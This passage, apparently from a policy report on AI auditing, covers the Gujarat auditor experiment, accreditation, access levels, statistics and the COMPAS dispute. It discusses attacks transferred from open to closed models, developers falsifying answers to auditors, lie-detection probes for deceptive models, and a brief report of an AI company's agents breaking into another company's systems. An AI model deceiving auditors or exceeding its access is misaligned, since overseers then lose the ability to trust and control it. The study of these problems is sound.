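The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules, starting in 2009. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

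Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the share was 59% in repeat measurements. The auditors had reported 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where a reading appears compliant without being suspiciously low.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more violations where the new rules applied, so better firms joining the scheme can't fully explain the improvement. Auditors still misreported some results under the new rules, placing too many plants just below the limit.

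Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary). Capping the few most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were real. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

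The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an accurate report.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment would have worked alone. They think each part depended on the others. Without repeat measurements, a plant could have bribed its assigned auditor, and without an adequate fee, the auditor might still have skipped the tests. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but this is weaker evidence because all the auditors under the new rules became eligible at once. The reforms did not get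 more plants to file an audit. About three in ten filed none in a given year under either set of rules.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. Gujarat then changed its system. According to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research centre J-PAL, with which the researchers are affiliated, software has assigned the state's auditors at random since 2015, so plants no longer choose their own. They still pay for the audit, but at a fixed price.

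### Would the same rules work for AI?

Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth in every third-party audit market, although they caution that their results may not hold in other sectors. A company that picks its AI auditor creates the same conflict of interest as a factory that picks its pollution auditor. It is less clear that the same remedy would work for AI audits, mainly because of its repeat measurements.

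In Gujarat, the law set the limit, and two teams measuring the same chimney with the same equipment should have got similar results. AI audits often have neither a legal limit nor a measurement on which two teams should agree. As with the applicant-ranking tool, the verdict can depend on the cutoff, so a second auditor who chose a different cutoff and reached a different verdict would not have shown that the first was dishonest. Repeat audits can therefore expose a false report only if a rule specifies the data, the measure and the cutoff. They would be much less useful for broad questions, such as whether a company manages its risks well.

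AI audits are easier to repeat than factory pollution audits, because pollution changes from day to day and a plant can run its filters just for the auditor's scheduled visit. A company can save the exact version of an AI model and the data from an audit, so a second auditor can repeat the first one's test on the same system. The regulator would still have to check that customers were using that version.

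Random assignment also requires enough competent auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, all certified to measure the same pollutants. An auditor who knows how to test a lending model may be of little use in a hospital, so a regulator would need a separate pool for each type of system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in markets where auditors need a long time to learn about a client. A lottery may not make much sense for the few companies that build the most advanced models.

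The Gujarat regulator could penalise a factory by cutting off its electricity. If nobody can penalise an AI company for a bad audit result, a more honest auditor may improve the report without changing the AI system.

The evidence is strong enough to conclude that companies should not choose their own auditors when an audit is meant to reassure others. It supports the full Gujarat package only where there is a fixed test and enough auditors. Elsewhere, a regulator could appoint a suitable auditor, set the fee and bill the company. That would remove much of the auditor's financial reason to be lenient, even without random assignment. Companies could still commission other audits for their own purposes, but these should not count as the independent check.

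Lam and colleagues would let the audited company pay the auditor if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest, as in finance. This is a reasonable compromise while the market can't support anything else. Financial auditing is not an entirely reassuring precedent, though. After Enron, American law created a body to supervise auditors and limited the other services they could sell to clients, but Duflo and colleagues point out that companies still hired their own auditors.

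### Who is qualified to audit?

*Who Audits the Auditors?*, a study of the field in 2022, identified 438 people at 189 organisations whose work related to AI audits. Of the 152 who answered a survey, only 56 had personally taken part in an audit. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, one of ten leading figures interviewed for the study, called AI auditing "sort of an aspirational category". The survey may not represent all auditors, and the field may have grown since.

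In earlier interviews, developers had already described many of the obstacles the researchers found, including a lack of necessary data, gaps in AI teams' knowledge, an overly quantitative idea of fairness, and companies with no commitment to fixing the problems. Paying auditors differently would solve few of these. The researchers recommended mandatory independent audits against clear standards, and said that auditors should involve the people a system is most likely to harm. They also called for formal evaluation of auditors, possibly through accreditation.

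*Outsider Oversight* also supports accreditation, and finds that auditors must be accredited in every scheme it examined where companies choose and pay a third-party auditor. There is good evidence that training helps. In one study, food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. The evidence for government licensing is weaker. Several studies found that stricter licensing had no meaningful effect on the quality of American accountants, and it can reduce the number of people available to do the work. Raji and colleagues therefore prefer accreditation by a professional organisation, with some public oversight.

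An accreditor needs to be able to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may do this if an auditor certifies a food supplier that is later linked to an outbreak of illness, or if the auditor refuses to hand over records. The threat is useful because accreditation is worth more to an auditor than one client's fee.

*Outsider Oversight* also proposes a national board to oversee AI auditors. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron to supervise the auditors of public companies. An AI board could decide whether auditors must rotate, ban them from selling other services to the companies they audit, and discipline those who break the rules. Some evidence suggests that the financial board improved audits. Auditors it could inspect did better work than those it could not, and its inspections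 drove some of the worse ones out of the market.

Accreditation could shut out journalists and campaign groups. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* describes an industry driven largely by traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital. If the rules suit only large firms with compliance departments, these groups may lose whatever access they have. *Outsider Oversight* recommends making accreditation available to them, and *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that audits by researchers and civil society are vital to oversight in the EU. A sensible rule would require a credential for issuing an official verdict or seeing confidential records, but not for testing a public product and publishing the result.

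### Choosing targets and protecting auditors

A regulator with a limited budget has to decide which systems to audit. Raji and colleagues propose a national database where people can report harm from algorithms, like the FDA's database of reported problems with drugs and medical devices. Regulators could then offer outside auditors contracts or rewards for investigating systems that attract repeated complaints. This would also give uncommissioned auditors a source of income other than the company under investigation.

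Complaints can be good evidence. In nursing homes, they predicted how well a home would do at its next inspection. But some groups complain less than others. People in poorer and minority neighbourhoods, for example, are less likely to report street problems to the city. With AI, many people don't know there is anything to report, so a complaints system needs to be paired with a duty to tell people when an algorithm is involved. Regulators should probably also audit some systems that nobody has complained about.

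An auditor should work from a question narrow enough to answer. *Outsider Oversight* recommends replacing "Is there bias?" with a question tied to an existing law, such as whether an advertising platform violates a particular part of the Fair Housing Act. This would make it easier to choose a test and harder for a company to argue afterwards that the auditor had used the wrong standard. But it would leave out harms that no law covers, so regulators would still need a broader complaints system to find them.

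Auditors also need access and legal protection. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying how it delivers advertisements, and the face recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that had been investigating it. *Outsider Oversight* proposes that a board vet auditors and arrange access limited to what each audit needs. Companies that object to revealing their models could follow the example of NIST's face recognition tests, in which vendors run their software through an interface that hides the model.

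Professional standards could limit the legal liability of auditors who follow them, but should not protect those who approve systems carelessly. An auditor who sold a company's secrets to a competitor would lose their professional credential. Lam and colleagues note that auditors may face liability for false assurance, and that the lack of standard procedures makes this risk hard to judge. Auditors who could show that they followed an agreed procedure would have a defence. If liability did not depend on whether auditors had done the required checks, it could deter careful auditors as well as careless ones.

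### What happens after the report

Hiring a good auditor achieves little if the company can hide the results. HireVue released its audit report only to people who signed a non-disclosure agreement. Raji and colleagues propose a registry of all audit reports, with at least a summary available to the public or to people who apply for access. Regulators would receive the findings directly, and a company could not publish only its favorable audits.

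Publishing audit results has drawbacks and does not always improve behaviour. Several American jurisdictions require restaurants to display hygiene grades, but a study of ten of these jurisdictions found inflated and inconsistent grades, and the scheme drew inspectors away from more serious hazards. AI grades could have similar problems if companies spent their effort disputing their grades, or if auditors gave nearly every company a good one. Results would be harder to inflate in a registry that listed the test, the result and the parts of the system the auditor did not examine, although people would find this more difficult to read than a single grade.

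There is a case for giving companies time to fix a problem before it is made public. The American accounting board keeps certain criticisms of an audit firm private if the firm corrects them within 12 months. For AI, the deadline should depend on the harm. A year may be reasonable for poor record-keeping, but not for a system that wrongly denies people medical care. The auditor should then test the system again instead of accepting the company's word that it has fixed the fault. Facebook said it would stop discriminating against minority users in job and housing advertisements, but repeated audits found that it was still doing so.

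## How much access, data and computing power does an auditor need?

Auditors usually want more access to an AI system than its owner wants to give. Companies object that outsiders could leak trade secrets or personal data. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, backed a letter that listed conditions in response. A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

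On-site access also doesn't settle what auditors can examine. OpenAI invited Apollo Research, a lab that tests whether models secretly work against their developers, to place six evaluators inside the company for four months. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research complained in December that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation.

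### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss serious faults. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so these auditors have to guess which ones might cause trouble. Auditors with white-box access, who can see the model's internals, can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on two closed models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, by developing them this way on an open-source model and then using them on the closed ones.

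An auditor with white-box access can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. Developers try to train harmful abilities out of a model, but fine-tuning it on a small number of examples can bring them back. An auditor who can't fine-tune the model may miss these abilities.

Looking inside a model can also provide better evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. Reading its conversations may turn up examples, but finding none proves little. If the auditor also finds no trace of the user's politics in the model's internal activity, it is more plausible that the chatbot doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics. This depends on whether the auditor's tools could detect such a trace, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that current tools are imperfect.

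*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* prioritizes black-box access, which Cen and Alur regard as the minimum for a meaningful audit. The same training data and methods can produce models that behave differently, so only queries to the finished model show what it does. The same black-box test also works on competing products and doesn't need rewriting when a company changes how its model works. Cen and Alur doubt that an auditor needs stronger access to measure selection rates.

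They accept that outputs can't show what the developers intended or whether they worked carefully. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's News Feed algorithm gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". In 2019, the company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the formula could have asked about the weighting much earlier.

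The two papers disagree less than their emphasis suggests, because they mostly discuss different kinds of audit. An auditor can count a hiring tool's outputs to show that it selects fewer women. But no number of harmless answers can prove that a chatbot will never help anyone build a weapon. Current white-box methods can't prove it either, though they give the auditor a better chance of finding a counterexample.

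### Trade secrets and privacy

Some laws explicitly limit what auditors can demand. The risk assessment rules in California's privacy law, for example, do not require a business to reveal trade secrets.

Companies' concerns about giving auditors more access have some basis. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators who see the probabilities a model gives to possible next words can work out details of its design. Evaluators who learn how its safety filters work could help attackers get around them, and those who work for several developers might carry know-how from one to another. But companies already take some of these risks with their customers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that people can use ordinary customer access to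 extract training data or to train a copycat model.

Well-tested safeguards can reduce the danger. A company can let auditors run their analyses on its own servers, so that the model never leaves them, or have auditors work in a secure room on site. Confidentiality agreements add a legal penalty for disclosure. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities, which also have secrets to protect. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to recruit them.

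These measures protect a company against leaks but not against an embarrassing report, and Casper and colleagues suspect that companies also refuse access to avoid embarrassment. An agreement can reasonably stop an auditor from publishing a model's design, but it should not let the company remove findings by calling them confidential. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the outside investigators' report. Casper and colleagues propose a process for settling objections to an auditor's requests for information, and a similar process could settle disputes over what to publish.

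Privacy is often easier to protect, because many audits don't need individual records. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined an algorithm that the tax authority used to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The institute had only tables that counted the algorithm's right and wrong decisions for each group, but its analysis later served in court as evidence of indirect discrimination. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits that relied on such tables, with random noise added to the counts to make it hard to infer anything about one person. The results remained reliable unless the noise was extreme or the sample was small. However, an auditor who relies on such tables has to trust whoever did the counting.

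### How many cases are enough?

Suppose an auditor checks a tool that passes or rejects people, and finds that it passes 50% of one group and 40% of another. The gap is 10 percentage points, but a different sample of people would have given a somewhat different figure. A standard formula for the 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain the estimate is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

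Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. If an auditor drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap.

With 100 people in each group, the square root is √(0.0025 + 0.0024) = 0.07, and 1.96 times that is about 0.14. The interval runs from about −4 to 24 points, so the tool may strongly favour the first group or slightly favour the second. With 1,000 people in each group, the interval runs from about 6 to 14 points, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the first group does better. Ten times as many people make the interval only about a third as wide, because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

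The size of the smaller group matters most. If the auditor has data on 2,000 people but only 100 are in the smaller group, the interval runs from about 0 to 20 points. Many audits have too few people in that group because minorities are small and companies often don't record who belongs to them.

A sample can also be large enough for one audit criterion and too small for another. In this example the impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. Even with 1,000 people in each group, a similar calculation gives a range of about 0.73 to 0.88 for the ratio. The auditor would know that the selection rates differed, but not whether the tool met the rule.

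Zaccour and colleagues show that small samples can mislead auditors even about which group is worse off. They trained a model to predict reoffending, using records of people released on parole in the US state of Georgia. The model labelled Black people as future reoffenders more often than white people, by 7 percentage points. When the simulated auditor received 1,000 records, over 10% of the samples appeared to show bias against white people instead. With 500 records, 25% did. The formula above would predict fewer reversals, so some of the error probably comes from other parts of the simulation, which retrained the model on a different share of the data each time. Auditors who have to run the model themselves also need complete records, because data lacking one important column could mislead them however many people it covered.

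The rules of an audit can give a company a reason to supply too little data. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a trial, where one side has the burden of proof. If the auditor presumes that a tool complies until the evidence shows otherwise, the company benefits from a small sample. With 100 people per group, the interval in the example includes zero, so the auditor could not reject the claim that the tool treats both groups equally, but this would not prove the claim.

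A regulator could reverse the presumption and make the company show that the gap is below a limit, such as 15 points. The company in the example would then fail with 100 people per group and pass with 1,000, so it would have a reason to hand over more records. New York City's rules for auditing hiring software call for enough data to be "statistically significant", but Cen and Alur point out that the rules don't specify which presumption applies.

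### Trading one resource for another

Goyal and colleagues simulated auditors to test whether one who lacks access, data or computing power can make do with more of another. Each simulated auditor was a "probe", a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task. The researchers varied how much of the audited model the probe had access to, how many queries or responses it was trained on, and how many adjustable numbers (parameters) it contained, which was their measure of computing power.

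They trained probes for every combination and recorded how well each performed. They then drew curves through the combinations that performed equally well, like contour lines on a map. If a probe with a lot of access and little data lies on the same curve as one with little access and a lot of data, an auditor can substitute one resource for the other. If more access doesn't change performance, an auditor has no reason to demand it. Someone may find a better probe, so the results show the minimum an auditor could achieve with given resources.

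#### Fairness gaps

In the first task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models for it to examine, each with five inputs and a different degree of unfairness. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries at a time.

With all but the smallest probes, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Larger probes reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and access to the models' internals by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, and the internals add little to what the outputs already show.

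The result for computing power may not carry over to real audits. The probe had to learn from examples how to estimate a gap, and with 100 queries it had thousands of numbers to process. A human auditor can subtract one average from the other on a laptop.

#### Falsified answers

A company can tailor its answers to an audit. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the test can adjust the model's outputs on it without fixing the underlying fault. In their second task, Goyal and colleagues simulated a simple version of this, with a developer who receives a query but reports the model's answer to a different one. The developer always chose a substitute query to which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

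They measured how well the probes detected falsified answers using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen falsified answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.50, and a probe that always ranks the falsified answer higher has an AUROC of 1.

Probes that saw only the model's yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Access to the score behind the answer raised this by 0.08 on average. Adding the internal layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05, bringing the average to about 0.69. That is still poor, but the average includes probes trained on a single query per model, which did little better than chance. For probes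 that saw more than the answers, more queries helped up to about 100 per model.

How much access an auditor needs also depends on how well the developer cheats. In another version of the experiment, the developer substituted the most similar query with the opposite answer, ignoring the model's confidence. The model tended to be unsure about these substitutes, so a probe with access to the model's scores could detect the cheating almost perfectly. But a developer who also faked the internal layers would be harder to catch than the one in the experiment.

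This is a problem for Cen and Alur's earlier case for black-box audits. They wrote that the results of such audits are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, although they listed manipulation as an open problem. The guarantee holds only if the answers come from the system in use. Auditors can often ensure this for a public product by testing it as ordinary customers, as Buolamwini and Gebru did for *Gender Shades*, but they can't do so for a model that a bank runs on its own computers.

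#### Lies

The third task used four real language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Their replies came from an existing dataset in which a user asked whether a statement was true. Hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. In one reply, a model says that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, is a type of traditional cuisine. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions, and had to identify the lies.

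The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probes.

| What the probe could see | 100 example replies | 3,000 example replies |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also the probabilities of the words | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also one internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five more internal layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Across all the settings, the first internal layer added about 0.13 to the score, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with one layer and 100 examples did slightly better than one with no layers and 3,000 examples, so on average more data could not fully replace access. With 3,000 examples, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Small probes using only the text scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, so a rule based on one model might require too much or too little access to another.

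Even a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 would not be reliable enough to justify accusing a model of lying. It might catch 95% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest replies. If 100 of 10,000 replies were lies, it would flag 95 lies and 495 honest replies, so about five in six flagged replies would be honest. Lies were much more common in the dataset, where they made up roughly half of the replies.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. One of the new tests used multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, asked by users who said they wanted to do harm. A reply counted as a lie if the model chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. The probes did no better than chance on two of the three models tested this way, and they did slightly worse with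 access to the internal layers than with only the word probabilities.

Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise when a model has been instructed to deceive, which helps little when the model lies for another reason. If so, training a probe on more examples of the same kind of lie could make it too specialised. On average, more examples did lower scores on new kinds of lies for probes that used the model's internal layers. This weakens the case for white-box access as a safeguard against deception, since an auditor can't know beforehand how a model will lie. Training on more varied examples might help more than deeper access.

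### What to ask for

These experiments are better evidence about which resource matters for a task than about how much of it a real auditor needs. The models in the first two tasks were tiny, and the data were artificial. The researchers also trained the probes on over a thousand similar models for which they knew the right answer, whereas an auditor may have only one model and no known answer to train on. Some of the published curves show the best of 64 attempts, which overstates how well the probes typically perform. The lie detection task used much larger models, but it covers only one kind of audit. The auditor had no documents, training data or chance to interview staff in any of the tasks.

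Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat access as a single scale on which more is always better. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information, and would reserve the highest mainly for models much more capable than earlier ones. That is a sensible way to decide how closely to examine a model, but the regulator also needs to consider what question the audit is meant to answer. An auditor measuring a fairness gap should ask for more cases before asking for the model's internals. One who suspects that the company is falsifying its answers needs either the internals or a way to test the system without the company's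 knowledge.

Auditors also need time, which Goyal and colleagues did not vary. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Running the replies in the lie detection task through all four models took only 2.4 hours of processor time, but designing a test, checking it and repeating it when something looks wrong can take longer than a week.

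## Why does the same kind of audit prove more in some sectors than in others?

An auditor of a hospital tool can often find out what happened to the patients it passed over, but an auditor of a lender's model can't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid their loans, even with full access to the model, all of the lender's records and plenty of time. This difference comes from the sector rather than the auditor, and it is a reason to expect the same kind of audit to prove more in some fields than in others.

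Four other features of a sector probably matter too.

| Condition | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| An agreed audit criterion | Two auditors can get the same numbers and reach opposite verdicts |
| Outcomes the auditor can observe | The auditor can count decisions but can't tell how many were mistakes |
| Data on the affected groups | A good average can hide a group for which the system works badly |
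| A stable system with a known use | The findings may describe a version or a use that no longer exists |
| A body that acts on the findings | The company can ignore an accurate report |

This list is a new synthesis of several sources, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The closest published list is in *Data Patching*, a study of public services in Bangladesh by Rahman, Ahmed and Sultana (2026). They write that an audit needs an object to examine, some observable link between its inputs and outputs, a standard, and somebody who can respond to the findings. They add that a changing system is harder to audit. They were describing single audits, so using such a list to compare whole sectors goes further than they did.

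### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a lender's model assesses 1,000 applicants. The lender approves 200 of them, and 190 repay. The auditor can report that 95% of the approved applicants repaid, which sounds excellent, but a creditworthy applicant who was turned away would care about a different figure: the share of creditworthy people whom the lender wrongly refused. If x is the number of refused applicants who would have repaid, that share is

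x / (190 + x)

Nobody knows how many of the 800 refused applicants would have repaid. If none would have, the model wrongly refused 0% of the applicants who would have repaid. If all of them would have, it wrongly refused 800 out of 990, or 81%. The lender made the right decision on between 190 and 990 of the 1,000 applicants, so the model's overall accuracy could be anything from 19% to 99%.

The lender might argue that it refused these people because they were riskier. If the auditor therefore assumes that they would have repaid no more often than the approved applicants, the top of the range falls only from 81% to 80%.

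Researchers call this the selective labels problem, a "label" being the recorded outcome. It also affects bail. A court can learn whether a defendant would commit a crime before trial only by releasing the defendant. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that past bail decisions therefore hide outcomes that risk scores are supposed to predict. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that measuring accuracy only on cases with recorded outcomes can overstate it. A score might look accurate for the defendants whom judges released, even if many of those they detained would not have committed a crime.

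Lenders have long tried to fill the gap with "reject inference", which uses the approved applicants to estimate how the refused ones would have behaved. One common version assumes that two applicants with the same recorded details are equally likely to repay, even if the lender approved only one of them. That assumption fails if the decision depended on something that nobody recorded. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) makes this point about judges, who probably know things about a defendant that the data leave out. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) reports that researchers tested the assumption behind reject inference in consumer credit and found that it held only under narrow conditions. The method also has little data to draw on if the lender never approves a certain kind of applicant.

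An experiment would give a better answer. Suppose the lender also lends to 100 of the 800 refused applicants, chosen at random, and 60 of them repay. The auditor can then estimate that about 480 of the 800 would have repaid, so the model wrongly refused about 72% of creditworthy applicants. Allowing for chance in the sample, the range is roughly 68% to 75%, compared with 0 to 81% without the experiment. But the other 40 loans go bad, and someone has to cover the losses. A journalist can't make a lender do this, though a regulator might be able to.

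Without such an experiment, the auditor can still compare approval rates. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that this measure does not depend on outcomes, which helps explain why it suits hiring, where the employer never sees how rejected candidates would have done the job. The measure is limited, though, because a lender could approve the same share of men and women while refusing far more of the women than of the men who would have repaid.

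An auditor who can't tell how accurate a lender's model is may still be able to show that the lender should replace it with a better one. For particular measures of accuracy and fairness, Liu and colleagues give a method for checking whether any possible values of the missing outcomes would make the current model a defensible choice. If none would, the method produces a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

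A hospital can better measure how many cases a tool misses. Suppose a tool flags 200 of 1,000 patients as likely to develop a serious infection. Staff follow all 1,000, and 60 become infected, including 45 the tool had flagged. The tool missed 15 of the 60, or 25%, and this figure doesn't rely on guesses about unseen patients.

This advantage has limits. Liu and colleagues point out that some health outcomes are visible only for patients who receive treatment or stay in contact with the health service. A tool that decides who gets a diagnostic scan has much the same problem as the lender, because disease may go unrecorded in patients who are never scanned. Treatment can also change the outcome. If nurses respond to a correct warning and prevent an infection, the warning will look like a false alarm in the records.

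### Two definitions of a fair score

Even when auditors can see the outcomes, they may disagree on how to judge them. The best-known example is COMPAS, the score that ProPublica investigated. It rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime, based partly on their answers to a questionnaire. Its developer, Northpointe, sold it to courts and other agencies across the United States.

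ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how journalists used a public records request to get the scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They matched the scores to criminal records and checked whether police had arrested each person for a new offence within two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
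|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| Of those with no new arrest, share rated higher risk (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Of those with a new arrest, share rated low risk (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share with a new arrest (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants because, among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk rating. Northpointe analysed the same data and rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that a higher-risk rating meant about the same thing for both races, since about six in ten people of each race who received one were later arrested again. ProPublica accepted this figure but replied that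 the score's mistakes still fell mainly on Black defendants.

Both sides were right about the numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a score generally can't satisfy both definitions of fairness when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people with a new arrest. Her proof rests on a formula that holds for any score that sorts people into two categories:

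FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, p the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value and FNR the false negative rate. A hypothetical score can illustrate why the formula forces a conflict. For both races, it gives a higher-risk rating to 60% of the people who will have a new arrest (FNR = 0.4), and 60% of its higher-risk ratings are correct (PPV = 0.6).

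Among 1,000 Black defendants, 510 will have a new arrest, and the score correctly flags 306 of them. Since four in ten flags are wrong, it must also flag 204 of the other 490, or 42%. Among 1,000 white defendants, 390 will have a new arrest, so the score correctly flags 234 and wrongly flags 156 of the other 610, or 26%. The gap in false positives follows from the difference in base rates, 51% and 39%, even though nobody designed the score to treat the two groups differently. It would disappear only if the base rates were equal or the score never wrongly flagged anyone.

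A designer can close the gap in false positive rates by giving up something else. Chouldechova calculates that if COMPAS's false positive rate and the reliability of its higher-risk ratings were the same for Black defendants as they are for white defendants, it would miss around 70% of the Black defendants who would be arrested again. The designer could instead let the ratings become somewhat less comparable, for instance by using different cutoffs for the two groups, and she thinks this may be preferable in some cases. An auditor can describe these options but has no authority to choose between them.

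This doesn't make ProPublica's finding a mistake. Chouldechova also shows that if courts punish higher-risk defendants more severely, a group with more false positives will receive harsher penalties on average, even among people who don't reoffend, which is a serious harm whatever its cause. But no rule specified which of the measures a risk score had to equalise, so the audit could show a disparity but not that COMPAS had failed to meet a required standard.

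The right fairness criterion also depends on the sector. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates suitable for hiring or university admissions, where the law may require something close to them, but hard to justify for predicting crime. An auditor of hiring software in the United States can at least start with the four-fifths rule.

Other weaknesses in the data matter less to this dispute than they might seem to. Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff was too low, but Chouldechova found that the gap in error rates persisted at higher cutoffs. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) later reported an important error in the files ProPublica had built to study new arrests within two years. The exact percentages may therefore be inaccurate, but the conflict between the two definitions doesn't depend on them.

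A harder problem is that arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the base rates and every other figure in the table partly measure policing, even if everyone agrees on a definition of fairness.

### Group data, changing systems and enforcement

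ProPublica could compare Black and white defendants because the Broward County sheriff's office recorded everyone's race. Many companies don't record race, and an auditor who has to guess it from names adds another source of error. Even in Broward County, ProPublica estimated from a random sample of 400 that it had matched 3.75% of scores to the wrong criminal records because of mistakes in names or dates of birth.

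Whether such data exist depends on more than the sector. ProPublica chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws, and the same audit might have been impossible in another state. Earlier, two researchers had reviewed 19 risk scores and found that most had been examined in only one or two American studies, often by the scores' own developers. One of them told ProPublica she could find no substantial set of American studies on whether the scores were racially biased.

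Observing outcomes also takes time, which is a problem if the system keeps changing. ProPublica had to wait two years to see whether each prediction came true. A company that updates its model every few months would have replaced it several times by then. The European Union's AI Act partly deals with this by requiring a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes, but the auditor would still have to wait for the outcomes. If a model has no fixed use, the auditor doesn't know which outcomes to wait for.

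Enforcement, unlike the other four conditions, affects what happens after an audit rather than what the auditor can prove. Penalties vary widely from one law to another. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists penalties of up to $1,500 per violation under New York City's hiring law and up to 6% of a platform's annual worldwide turnover under the EU's Digital Services Act. A large employer could treat the New York penalty as a minor expense, but any board would take the EU penalty seriously.

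### When the parts work but the system fails

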